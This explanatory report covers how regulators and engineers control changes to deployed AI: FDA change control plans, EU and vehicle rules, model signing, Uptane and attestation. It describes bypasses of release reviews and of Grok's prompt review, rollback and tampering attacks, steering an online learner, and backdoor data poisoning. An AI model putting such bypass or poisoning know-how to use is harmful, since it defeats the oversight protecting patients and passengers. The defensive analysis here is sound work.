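Consider a program that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays of adults and moves suspicious images to the front of the radiologist's queue. A radiologist still reads every image. Sixty hospitals use the same approved version, which finds 90% of collapsed lungs and raises a false alarm on 8% of images without one. A much shortened plan might look like this:

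| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change A | Retrain on newer images from the same types of machine, at most four times a year, to reduce false alarms |
| Change B | Accept images from two more named makes of X-ray machine |
| How changes apply | Company staff install the same version at all 60 hospitals |
| Data | Test images come from five hospitals that supply no training images; two radiologists label each image and a third settles disagreements |
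| Retraining | Only the weights may change; retraining starts after 20,000 new labelled images, or earlier if monitoring finds drift |
| Evaluation | 600 images with a collapsed lung and 1,400 without; the program must find at least 88% overall and 85% on portable machines, with false alarms at or below 8%; the company also compares it with the original and current versions |
| Update | Two weeks' notice to hospitals; new performance figures in the labelling; monthly review of reported misses |
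| Impact assessment | Training for fewer false alarms may cause more misses, so no gain in false alarms can excuse a result below either detection minimum |

After the first retraining, the candidate finds 546 of the 600 collapsed lungs (91%) and raises 84 false alarms on the 1,400 other images (6%). It finds 132 of the 150 collapsed lungs on images from portable machines (88%). The change is on the list, the team has followed the protocol and the candidate has passed, so the company can install the candidate, update the labelling and record what it did, without making a new submission.

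The candidate from the second retraining has better overall results, finding 552 collapsed lungs (92%) and raising only 70 false alarms (5%). But on portable machines it finds 123 of 150 (82%), which is below the minimum, so the company can't release it to the hospitals. The company could rerun the test if it discovered, say, that a fault had corrupted the image files, but not because the result was disappointing.

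Then a children's hospital asks to use the program. The device is approved for adults, so the plan doesn't cover extending its indications to children. The company would need new authorisation even if its tests on children went perfectly. By contrast, a future plan could include a claim about adults over 80, because they belong to the original population.

FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the guidance, uses a similar hypothetical case. An imaging system sold with a drug highlights possible cancers, and its plan allows changes that speed up detection as long as accuracy stays above a set level. Retraining makes image processing 20% faster and leaves accuracy statistically equivalent to the baseline, so the manufacturer can make the change under the plan. A version for use with a different dose of the drug needs a new submission.

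A reviewer should notice that the invented plan doesn't require new test images after a failure. When the second retraining fails, the developers know that portable images are the problem, so they will probably collect more of them, retrain and test on the same 150 images. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) point out that a sealed test set stops being independent once its results guide revisions. They recommend keeping some cases back for the release decision, or setting a fixed protocol that limits how much developers learn from repeated testing. The X-ray company could promise to replace the test images after every failure, but it would have to pay radiologists to label new ones.

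### From the first proposal to generative devices

FDA introduced the idea in a discussion paper in April 2019 and returned to it in an action plan in January 2021. It published draft guidance in April 2023, just over three months after section 515C became law, and final guidance in December 2024. The current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps the same three parts. Manufacturers' first plans appeared before the guidance was final, and law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) describes how policy emerged by precedent in the meantime.

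By August 2026 FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of which do not use generative AI, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Outsiders should be able to see the details of individual plans, because FDA recommends that each device's public summary describe the planned modifications, the tests and the performance a modified version has to reach.

Generative AI is harder to fit into this scheme. A device might use another company's language model to draft a patient's notes, and that company could replace the model at any time. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on such devices. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's account, lists three sources of change that the paper discusses: the manufacturer's own updates or retraining, continuing evolution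 of the model, and updates by the developer of a third-party foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others build on). The options under consideration range from documenting the change in the manufacturer's quality system to obtaining authorisation before making it, and change control plans are one possible mechanism.

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and that it does not address whether existing law would permit the approaches it discusses. Comments close on 19 October 2026.

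The maker of such a device cannot describe in its change plan a modification that the supplier has not announced. It could instead plan its response, for instance by fixing the model version in its contract and promising to test any replacement before switching. That works only if the supplier keeps the old version available and gives notice. Without those terms, the device's behaviour could change before its maker had started the protocol.

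Evaluation is also harder because there is no single correct way to write a clinical note, whereas an X-ray reader either finds a collapsed lung or misses it. Developers increasingly use another language model as a judge to score notes. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that, across eight designs, such judges did little better than chance at telling an intact note from the same note with a fact removed. In an audit of three commercial note-writing products, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A plan that used a judge would therefore have to fix the judge's model, instructions and pass mark in advance, and clinicians would need to check the judge's verdicts independently.

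The discussion paper also suggests periodic benchmarking, clinicians' review of samples, and monitoring for declining performance after release. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* doubts that these measures will replace much of the evidence needed before release. The FDA has said before that data collected later can fill gaps in that evidence, but in the blog's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept later data as a substitute.

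### Other regimes

The European Union's AI Act has a similar boundary. Under Article 3(23), a change made after a system reaches the market is a substantial modification if it alters the intended purpose the provider had assessed. So is a change that the provider did not plan in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but for systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

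González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, compare the Act with the American plans and find that they take the same basic approach. A manufacturer that documents its intended changes at first approval may make them without re-approval if the device stays safe and effective for the same use. Both also call for monitoring in service and measures against bias.

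The US and the EU differ in who reviews the plan. In the US, it always goes to FDA. Under the EU's AI Act, a specialist assessment body examines some products, but providers of many stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own, so they can predetermine changes without outside approval. A hospital that substantially modified a high-risk system would take on the legal duties of its provider, which matters for hospitals that want to retrain a product on local patients.

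The European scheme also has little track record. The Act came into force in August 2024, but the Omnibus amendments of July 2026 postponed its high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

For road vehicles, UN Regulation 156 requires the authority to certify the manufacturer's system for managing software updates. The manufacturer then uses that system to judge whether each update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the manufacturer needs an extension of the approval or a new one. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, ties the approved software to an identification number. Neither regulation includes a list of future retrainings like the American one. A shuttle maker could fix a display without new approval, but it would have to return to the authority each time a new pedestrian classifier altered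 approved braking behaviour.

Aviation authorities have been more cautious about learning in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its 2024 concept paper on machine learning to models trained offline and frozen before use. In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International have drafted a joint process standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for models trained offline.

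| Regime | What triggers new approval | Learning in use |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, medical devices | A significant change outside an authorised plan | Possible if the plan covers automatic changes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A substantial modification | Permitted; changes determined in advance need no new assessment |
| UN Regulations 156 and 157, road vehicles | An update that affects approved characteristics | No specific provision |
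| EASA, aircraft | A major change to the approved design | Outside the 2024 concept paper |
| FAA, aircraft | A major change to the approved design | Treated in the roadmap as a separate problem from frozen models |

The aviation rules allow design organisations to handle minor changes under their own approved procedures. Retraining a network that performs a safety function would be difficult to classify as a minor change, because its developers could not show from the size of the weight changes that its behaviour had hardly changed.

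### Approving versions that no regulator has seen

One argument for approving changes in advance is that it avoids the delay of re-approval. González and colleagues explain that medical imaging models lose accuracy as scanners, patients and diseases change, while re-approval is slow and expensive. In July 2023, only seven of 35 European assessment bodies tracked by one service were offering audits within a year. They also cite a finding that 2% of AI devices authorised in the United States had reported an update with new data. This suggests that regular retraining was uncommon under the older arrangements, though it does not measure how many devices were out of date, since some of the other 98% may not have needed an update.

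Critics object that the regulator is authorising software it has never examined. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, call the general difficulty "the update problem". A regulator that approves a learning system may expose patients to risks that develop later, but one that permits only frozen models gives up much of the benefit of learning. They sympathise with critics of the 2019 proposal, who complained that it gave little indication of how monitoring would work and even suggested that manufacturers could monitor themselves.

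The later guidance addresses part of this complaint. Manufacturers now have to describe their monitoring plans and set acceptance criteria before they know the results, which makes bad results harder to explain away. A regulator reviewing any neural network also relies mostly on test results, since nobody can establish that a network is safe by reading its weights. The American scheme therefore gives up less scrutiny than it may seem to, but it removes independent review of the results before release. The manufacturer runs the tests, decides whether the version has passed and keeps the records. In later submissions, FDA does not intend to re-examine whether changes made under the plan were adequate.

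How much that matters depends on how well the criteria cover the ways an update could fail. González and colleagues note that neither the American nor the European rules define what counts as an improvement or a deterioration. They want manufacturers to decide in advance how to weigh different measures, and what to do when a new version is better for some patients and worse for others. Without its minimum for portable machines, the X-ray plan would have allowed the second retraining.

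Advance approval is easiest to defend for narrow changes, such as retraining the same model for the same task on the same type of image. Developers know many of the ways such retraining can go wrong and can test for them. The case is weaker for a plan that lets a manufacturer replace the network design, add new inputs and broaden the claims made for the system at once, because little of the original evidence would then apply to the result.

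The American rules also limit how far a series of changes can drift from the version the agency examined. Comparing each candidate with the original device, as well as the last version, guards against bio-creep, the gradual decline that individually approved changes can cause. Under Section 515C, a company claiming that its device is equivalent to one with a plan must compare it with the version authorised before any planned changes. A modified version can serve as the comparison device, or predicate, only after the agency has cleared it in a later submission.

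### When each unit changes differently

Everything so far assumes that all 60 hospitals run the same version. If each copy of the X-ray reader learned from its own hospital's images, the copies would become increasingly different, as would shuttles that learned online. Hatherley and Sparrow call differences between copies at the same moment synchronic variation, and argue that earlier discussions focused too much on change over time. Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and record-keeping, so the same image may eventually trigger an alarm at one hospital but not at another.

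FDA lets a plan include local adaptations if the manufacturer explains which local conditions justify them. Testing local versions takes much more data than testing a common version, which needs 2,000 labelled test images per update, or 8,000 a year if the company updates it four times and uses new images each time. Sixty local versions would need 480,000 a year. Many hospitals could not supply their share, because a hospital that sees 40 collapsed lungs a year would take 15 years to collect 600 cases.

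The chance of a serious failure somewhere also rises. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance per year of going badly wrong, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the 60 does so is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45.

Hatherley and Sparrow worry that one such failure could destroy support for all the copies. They also point out that doctors need to know how far to trust a program's output. A doctor who works at two hospitals would have to learn how two programs with the same name behave, and both might change again before the next shift. Patients could also receive unequal care if one hospital's copy became better than another's.

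Federated learning can avoid the divergence. Each hospital trains on its own data and sends the results to a shared model, so every site can use the same version without pooling patients' records. This requires compatible data and computing equipment at each hospital, which some cannot afford. Implanted devices would have to transmit what they learn and receive updates, which adds privacy and hacking risks. A common model may also serve some patients worse than a local one would. Hatherley and Sparrow conclude that in an important set of cases, users will have to accept variation or do without adaptive systems.

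Some devices allow a more modest option. The X-ray reader gives each image a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The company could keep the network identical everywhere and let each hospital choose its threshold within an approved range. Raising the threshold cannot add alarms, true or false, so the highest setting gives the fewest detections and the lowest gives the most false alarms. If the program meets its detection minimums at the highest setting and its false-alarm limit at the lowest, every setting in between also passes on the same test images. The company could therefore test the entire range with one set of 2,000 images.

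## Keeping unauthorised changes out of the model and its software

A change control plan can't by itself stop a developer from releasing a forbidden version, or an outsider from swapping an approved file for another. To prevent such changes, manufacturers need checks at every stage from the server where they train a model to the device that runs it, because someone could try to alter the model in storage, on its way to the device or while it is running.

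Suppose the shuttle developers have corrected their classifier's trouble with people on the ground, and the result passes every test. They call it version 12, and the 200 shuttles still run version 11. Version 12 leaves the training server as a 100 MB file that holds 25 million weights of four bytes each. It then meets these checks:

| Check | What happens | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
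| Provenance record | The training server records the data, code and settings behind the file | A file of unknown origin, or one trained on unapproved data | False entries; faults in approved data |
| Separation of duties, two-person approval | Someone who did not train the model has to approve its release | One person acting alone | Collusion; a second person who approves without looking |
| Hash and signature | The release server signs a fingerprint of the file | Any later change to the file; a file from someone without the key | A stolen or misused key; unsafe behaviour |
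| Secure delivery | The shuttle compares signed records from two separate servers | Tampering by someone who controls only one server | A bad model that authorised people signed |
| Rollback protection | The shuttle rejects version numbers below the highest it has installed | An old, validly signed version with a known flaw | A new version with a new flaw |
| Secure boot | Each program checks the next one before starting it | Altered software in storage | Changes made after start-up |
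| Attestation | The shuttle's computer sends a signed report of what it is running | Shuttles on the wrong version | Changes since the last measurement |
| Memory checks | Software rechecks the weights while the shuttle is in service | Weights corrupted by a fault or by tampering | Changes between checks, or outside the weights |

### Who produced the file and who approved it

A provenance record for version 12 would identify the training images, code, settings and server, and give the model file's hash, a short number calculated from the file's contents. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, treats such a record as a claim that an identified party makes about a model. Other claims might give only the file's hash, or report the model's score on a test. If a claim is false, users know whom to stop trusting, but they may already have installed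 the model. An accurate record can also list training images that somebody has tampered with, and that problem needs separate defences.

The coalition recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. It also sees value in a second signature at publication. For version 12, the training server would sign the file when training ended, and the testers would record the hash of the file they tested. The release server would reject any file with a different hash, to keep the developers from accidentally shipping a file other than the one tested.

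Separation of duties means that nobody who trains a model can also release it alone. Suppose each reviewer approves 5% of the releases that should fail. Two reviewers who judge independently would both approve only 0.25% of them, but if the second always follows the first, the figure stays at 5%. An operator therefore gains more from a second reviewer with a different job and different evidence, such as a safety engineer who reads the slice results, than from another member of the training team.

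### How a signature works

Signing a file starts with hashing it, commonly with SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a digest. Changing a single weight produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. But a digest published beside the file is not enough by itself, because whoever replaces the file may be able to replace the digest too.

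The signer therefore has a pair of keys: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. In RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, the public key consists of two numbers, *n* and *e*, and the private key is a third number, *d*. For a calculation small enough to check by hand, let *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, and suppose the file's digest is 14. "Mod 33" means the remainder after division by 33.

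signature = 14⁷ mod 33 = 20

The developers send the file and the number 20 to the shuttle. Its computer calculates the digest of the file it received, and separately applies the public key to the signature:

20³ mod 33 = 8,000 mod 33 = 14

The two results match, so this is the file that someone with the private key signed. If the file had changed in transit and its digest were 9, the comparison would fail.

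The keys work as a pair because 33 = 3 × 11, and *e* × *d* = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Anyone who can split *n* into its two prime factors can calculate the private key. This is easy for 33, but a real *n* has more than 600 digits, and no known method can factor it on an ordinary computer in a useful amount of time. Real systems also pad the digest before signing it.

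This calculation does not depend on what the classifier does with an image, so a poor classifier can have a valid signature. The Coalition for Secure AI accepts that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, although a developer can include test results in the signed record. The signature then protects the reported score against later editing, but it does not show that the testers measured it properly.

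### Model signing in 2025 and 2026

A model is usually a collection of files. Besides the weights, there may be a configuration file, and a language model also needs a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. If developers signed each file separately, somebody could combine validly signed files from different versions. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which brings together companies and volunteers, has produced a common way to prevent this. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced its signing software in April 2025. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) described the format, in which a manifest lists every file with its hash and one signature covers the whole manifest.

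To verify the model, a user checks the manifest's signature, recalculates the hash of each file and compares the results with the hashes listed in the manifest. If any hash differs, the model fails verification. For the shuttles, the manifest should include the confidence threshold above which the classifier reports a person. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 could make the classifier miss many more people without changing any weights.

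Private keys can leak, and anyone with a leaked key can sign anything. OpenSSF's software can use ordinary keys, but it also supports Sigstore, a service that spares signers from keeping keys for long. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a Sigstore publication, explains that the developer or the training system first proves its identity through a login service. Sigstore then issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, and records the signature and certificate in a transparency log. An insider whose account has signing rights can still sign a model, and the log helps only if someone at the company reads it and recognises the entry as wrong. Sigstore therefore overstates what the log can do when it says that monitoring it prevents a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them.

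Some large publishers adopted signing quickly. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Google's model-sharing site Kaggle signed models automatically at upload under the uploader's identity. A signature made at upload would not reveal earlier tampering on the developer's own server.

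Fewer users check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) found that verifying a model when a server downloads it was still a manual step. Kliukovkin has proposed building this check into KServe, a widely used platform for running models on groups of servers. The proposal, still under review in July 2026, would block start-up if a hash failed to match, the checking software crashed or the signature were missing. Without the last condition, somebody who controlled the storage could bypass the check by deleting the signature.

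The time that hashing adds depends on when the server calculates the hash. A plain download of a 140 GB model, about the size of a large language model, took 2,220 seconds. Hashing the data as it arrived made no measurable difference (less than 0.1%), while hashing it afterwards raised the total to 3,407 seconds, 53% more, because the server had to read the whole file from disk again. Neither method protects the file after the check. Another program with access to the same storage could still alter it, and if only the model server restarts, it loads the stored copy without a new check.

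### The signed file may not be the one that runs

A vehicle's computer often runs a compressed version of the trained network. Quantisation compresses a network by storing each weight in fewer bits. At one byte per weight, version 12 would shrink from 100 MB to 25 MB. The compressed file has a different hash, so a signature on the original doesn't cover it.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how often an outsider could confirm that a compressed language model came from its stated source. They examined the 200 most downloaded repositories in one popular format on the sharing site Hugging Face, 198 of which had a usable file. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file, partly because the format has no field for the compiler and processor settings that affect rounding.

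Liu and Tsai examined four repositories that left out some settings but gave their other inputs. From the published information alone, they could not reproduce any of the files in a common 4-bit format. When they supplied two missing settings, seven of the eight files they were trying to reproduce matched bit for bit on one type of processor, and five matched on another.

Approximate matching is a poor substitute for exact matching. If legitimate conversions differ slightly from one computer to another, a checker has to tolerate small differences, and may therefore miss tampering that is just as small. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random changes to as many as about 0.2% of the weights could go undetected, and their statistical check missed a carefully targeted change. In the shuttle classifier, 0.2% would be 50,000 weights. One compiler setting made the conversion identical on every platform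 they tested, and raised the model's prediction error, measured as perplexity, by only 0.06%.

The shuttle developers have an easier task because they do the conversion themselves. They can keep the compiler settings fixed, sign the compressed file and record which original it came from. They also need to run their safety tests on the compressed file, since rounding the weights may change the classifier's output on borderline images.

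### Delivering the update, and keeping old versions out

An ordinary signature has no expiry date, so if version 9 had a dangerous flaw, its signature is still valid, and someone who controls the download server could offer that version to the shuttles again. Signing makes a distributor's changes to a model detectable. The Coalition for Secure AI goes further and says that signing completely eliminates the risk of such changes, but as Kliukovkin points out, a distributor could still substitute an older model signed by the same developer.

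The Update Framework, an open design for secure software updates, deals with this by signing several records as well as the file. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* names four signing roles:

- **Root** establishes which keys are valid for the other roles, and can revoke them.
- **Targets** gives the hash and size of each file.
- **Snapshot** lists which versions of those records belong together.
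- **Timestamp** shows whether anything new is available.

The records expire, and a device rejects any that are older than those it has already seen. If an attacker keeps sending last month's records to hide version 12, the shuttle will detect this when they expire. The root keys matter most, so the framework divides control of them among several holders. According to Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a quorum of these holders must sign before another group of keys becomes valid.

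Uptane adapts the framework for road vehicles, and its standard mentions automated shuttles as a possible use. Uptane has two servers, called repositories. The Image repository holds the update files and signed information about them, and the Director repository selects the files each vehicle should install. A shuttle that performs full verification installs version 12 only if the records from both repositories agree. The design assumes that an attacker may take over either repository, including the keys on it, but not both.

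Some vehicle computers are too slow for full verification, so Uptane allows partial verification, which skips the Image repository's records. Anyone who steals the Director's signing key could make those computers install malicious software. A computer powerful enough to run an image classifier should have no difficulty with full verification.

Uptane also aims to prevent an attacker from installing a set of valid but incompatible files. On the shuttles, an attacker might combine the version 12 classifier with tracking software configured for version 11. Each file would have a valid signature, but nobody would have tested them together.

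The standard lets the developers require two roles to sign the same record for an image, which makes two-person approval much harder to bypass. They could give one key to the release team and the other to the safety team. The shuttles would then reject version 12 without both signatures, even if a release engineer had full control of the company's servers.

To prevent rollback, the shuttle keeps the highest version number it has accepted in storage that an attacker can't easily reset, and rejects any update with a lower number. If the operator wants to return to the version 11 weights after a fault, it can re-release them as version 13.

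Uptane explicitly does not cover attacks on the developers' build system or malware inside a trusted package. If the developers sign a bad model, Uptane will still deliver it.

### Checks inside the shuttle

In secure boot, a small program in permanent memory holds a public key and verifies the next program before starting it. That program verifies the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. Nobody can alter the first program without physically changing the hardware. These checks protect the classifier only if the last program also verifies the model's manifest. If the checks stop at the operating system, the shuttle could start verified software and still load an altered model. The best time for this last check is just before the weights are loaded into memory.

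Attestation lets the operator check which software each vehicle is running. Uptane's *Best Practices* recommends that each computer in a vehicle have a unique key for signing reports of its software version, with the matching public key in the Director's inventory. After an update, the operator might learn that 197 shuttles run version 12 and three still run version 11. These reports are only as reliable as the software that writes them. In a stronger form of attestation, a separate security chip records the hash of each program and model as it loads, then signs the list together with a random number the operator has just sent. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old report.

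The weights may then stay in memory for days, where a hardware fault or an attacker could change them. Hashing them again every minute would use less than 0.1% of one processor core's time, since a 25 MB file takes 0.05 seconds at 500 MB per second. But a corrupted classifier could still run for almost a minute before the next check, and at 20 km/h the shuttle would travel up to 333 metres in that time.

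*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) checks a network's weights for changes as the network runs. It divides the weights into groups and stores a two-bit checksum for each group. If a group's recalculated checksum differs from the stored one, it sets every weight in that group to zero. The researchers tested it on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, after flipping ten damaging bits. It detected 9.6 of the flips on average and restored accuracy from below 1% to above 69%. In simulation, it added less than 1% to the running time.

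These are good results for so little extra work, but they apply to the kind of damage the method was designed for. A two-bit checksum has only four possible values, so some changes will leave it the same, which practically never happens with a 256-bit digest. The repair also creates a problem for the safety case, because a classifier with a group of weights set to zero is a new version that nobody has tested on people on the ground, even if its overall accuracy is almost back to normal. The shuttle would do better to stop or switch to a second copy of the approved weights.

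Checking the weights in small blocks can shorten the delay without the weakness of a tiny checksum. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses a Merkle tree, in which software hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until one root hash remains. With 1,024 blocks there are ten levels of pairing, so developers who change one block need to recalculate only its hash and the ten above it. A shuttle could also check one block of about 24 kB with each camera frame. At ten frames a second, it would check the whole model in about 102 seconds, or sooner if it checked several blocks per frame.

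### The duties in UN Regulation 155

UN Regulation 155 makes cyber security a condition of approval for road vehicles, alongside the update rules in Regulation 156. The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cyber security management system, which lasts for up to three years. The system must cover vehicles during development, production and use, and include ways to assess risks, test defences, monitor for attacks, respond to them and manage risks from suppliers. The manufacturer must report its monitoring results to the authority at least once a year.

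An annex to the regulation lists threats that the manufacturer must consider, including misuse of update procedures and abuse of privileges by staff. The regulation doesn't require Uptane or a particular signature format, and it has no separate rules for learned components. A shuttle maker would have to decide for itself that the classifier's weights and thresholds need the same protection as the braking software, and defend that decision to the authority.

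### When the person with the keys skips a step

In the earlier example, an engineer sent a new classifier to 30 shuttles before the safety review had finished. If that engineer holds the only release key, the signature is valid and every hash matches. Uptane delivers the file, secure boot accepts it, and attestation correctly reports a signed version. Only a check for the approval itself could stop the release.

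The release key is safer in a server that no individual can use freely. The server would sign version 12 only after it found a completed test report for the same hash and approvals from two named people. The developers should also need two approvals to change the server's rules, or the hurried engineer could switch the checks off first. The company also needs an emergency procedure, because if the normal review takes six weeks and there is no official way to release an urgent correction, people will be tempted to bypass the review. It could shorten the tests and limit the release to a few shuttles, but keep both approvals.

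In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes xAI's explanation that somebody made an unauthorised modification to the Grok response bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said that its existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident".

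This is the company's own account. xAI did not disclose who had made the change, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* notes, and it did not explain how that person got round the review. It announced three kinds of control:

- It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.
- It would monitor Grok constantly, so that staff could respond faster to problems its automated systems missed.
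- It would publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where, according to IT-Online, the public could comment on every change.

The first control addresses the failure xAI described, provided that the running service rejects any prompt without the required approvals. If the review is only a rule for staff, somebody with access to the live system can bypass it again. Monitoring can shorten an incident, but only after users have seen the answers. Publication lets outsiders examine the official prompt, but they would still need evidence that the live service uses the same text. Attestation provides that kind of evidence for the shuttles.

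An operator that uses a language model should put the prompt in the signed manifest, along with any settings and stored instructions that affect the answers, because the prompt can change while the weights stay the same. It should also keep the old prompt so that it can compare behaviour before and after a suspicious change. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that xAI later blamed the same unauthorised prompt change for Grok's answers casting doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. An operator could test such an explanation directly by running the same questions with both prompts.

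### When a supplier changes the model

The shuttle operator might also depend on another company's language model, for example to turn passengers' spoken requests into destinations. If the supplier replaces that model without notice, part of an approved system changes without the operator's authority, even though nobody has stolen or misused a key.

Version pinning means specifying exactly which version to use. An operator that runs the model on its own servers can pin the file's hash, and any other file will fail the check. A name such as "latest" doesn't give this protection, because the supplier can point it at a different file. Even if a check approves the current file, the name may point to another one by the time the download starts.

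With a hosted model, the operator never receives the weights, so it cannot hash them. It can request a dated version by name, but it has to trust the supplier not to change the model behind that name. Attestation could in principle let the operator check this, by having secure hardware at the supplier sign a statement of which model processed the request. Without attestation, the operator depends on its contract and its own tests.

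A notice clause should define a change broadly enough to include new weights, heavier compression, a different hidden prompt and new content filters, since any of these can alter the model's answers. The operator also needs early access to the new version, so that it can finish testing while the old one is still available. If the operator's review takes six weeks and the supplier gives 30 days' notice, then for 12 days the operator must either run an unreviewed model or switch the feature off. The supplier may reasonably insist on making urgent security fixes at once, in which case the contract can require immediate notice and the operator can fall back on a touchscreen list of stops.

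Acceptance tests serve two purposes here. Before a planned switch, the operator runs the new version on requests typical of its passengers, including strong accents, background noise and places with similar names. It can also send a fixed set of test requests every day to look for changes that nobody announced. If a new version mishandles a proportion *q* of requests that the old one got right, the chance that at least one of *k* representative test requests reveals it is

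1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵏ*.

With 150 requests a day, this is 95% when *q* is 2%, but only 14% when *q* is 0.1%. Language models may also word the same answer differently from day to day. The operator should therefore score whether the model chose the right destination, and measure how much the score normally varies before treating a drop as evidence of a change.

With daily tests, an unannounced change can stay in service for up to a day, and a small one for longer. The operator can reduce the harm by limiting what the language model controls. If the model can only choose from a list of approved stops, and the shuttle asks the passenger to confirm the choice, a change that makes the model worse will annoy passengers and waste their time, but it can't send a shuttle down an unassessed road.

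## When the training data is the way in

A shuttle that learned online could pass every check on its software and still learn unwanted behaviour, because its parameters would depend on what it encountered in the street. The Safety Critical Systems Club holds that such a change can't be unauthorised because engineers approved the learning mechanism before release, but whether that is right depends on exactly what they approved.

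### Authority over the mechanism and over the data

Let *θₜ* stand for the component's parameters at step *t*, *Dₜ* for the data that arrive during that step, and *U* for the learning rule. Then

*θₜ₊₁* = *U*(*θₜ*, *Dₜ*).

Approval before release fixes *U* and the starting parameters but not the training data, so whoever supplies that data has some control over how the shuttle behaves later.

Suppose each shuttle estimates, for every kerb on its route, the proportion *p* of waiting people who step into the road, and slows down wherever *p* is at least 10%. After each observation it replaces *p* with *p* + 0.01(*x* − *p*), where *x* is 1 if the person stepped out and 0 if not. At one kerb, *p* is 20%. Some teenagers then spend an afternoon standing there without crossing. Each observation multiplies *p* by 0.99, and after 69 of them

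*p* = 0.20 × 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.09997,

so the shuttle no longer slows down. Nobody has altered a file, stolen a key or skipped a review.

There is still a good case for the guidance's reading. Continuous learning has no release step at which anyone could grant or refuse permission, so it makes little sense to ask who authorised each small change. Regulators already approve procedures in advance when they accept change control plans. The guidance also protects the data under a different objective, where the Safety Critical Systems Club asks for configuration management that guards training data against accidental or unauthorised changes. The Club warns that a few malicious samples can create a backdoor, and adds that online learners may need safeguards so that they learn only from suitable data. On this view, the shuttle's designers left out a safeguard and the adaptation was inappropriate, but calling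 it unauthorised as well would add nothing.

The guidance suggests checking that each new input is sufficiently similar to the original training data or to inputs already seen in service, which lets the range of acceptable data grow gradually. This safeguard is the weak point. People standing at a kerb are very ordinary inputs, so the teenagers would pass the check. An attacker could also move the limit gradually by repeatedly offering inputs just inside it.

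A similarity check tests what the data look like, but not who is authorised to supply them or how much they may supply. The operator should therefore state in the safety case which sources the component may learn from, how much each may contribute, and who may add a source. Learning from an excluded source would then be an unauthorised adaptation, even if the learning mechanism was approved. The public would presumably remain an allowed source, but a limit on how much the component can learn from one kerb in one afternoon would have stopped the teenagers.

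### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means planting misleading examples in a model's training data to change its behaviour. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known early case of the public steering a system this way. Microsoft launched it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Some of these messages were just words a user had asked Tay to repeat, so learning does not explain all of them.

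Tay's failure was visible, but a backdoor is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a sticker on a sign. Regression tests are unlikely to include a trigger that only the attacker knows, so a poisoned classifier could meet every minimum the shuttle operator had set.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data to poison it. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

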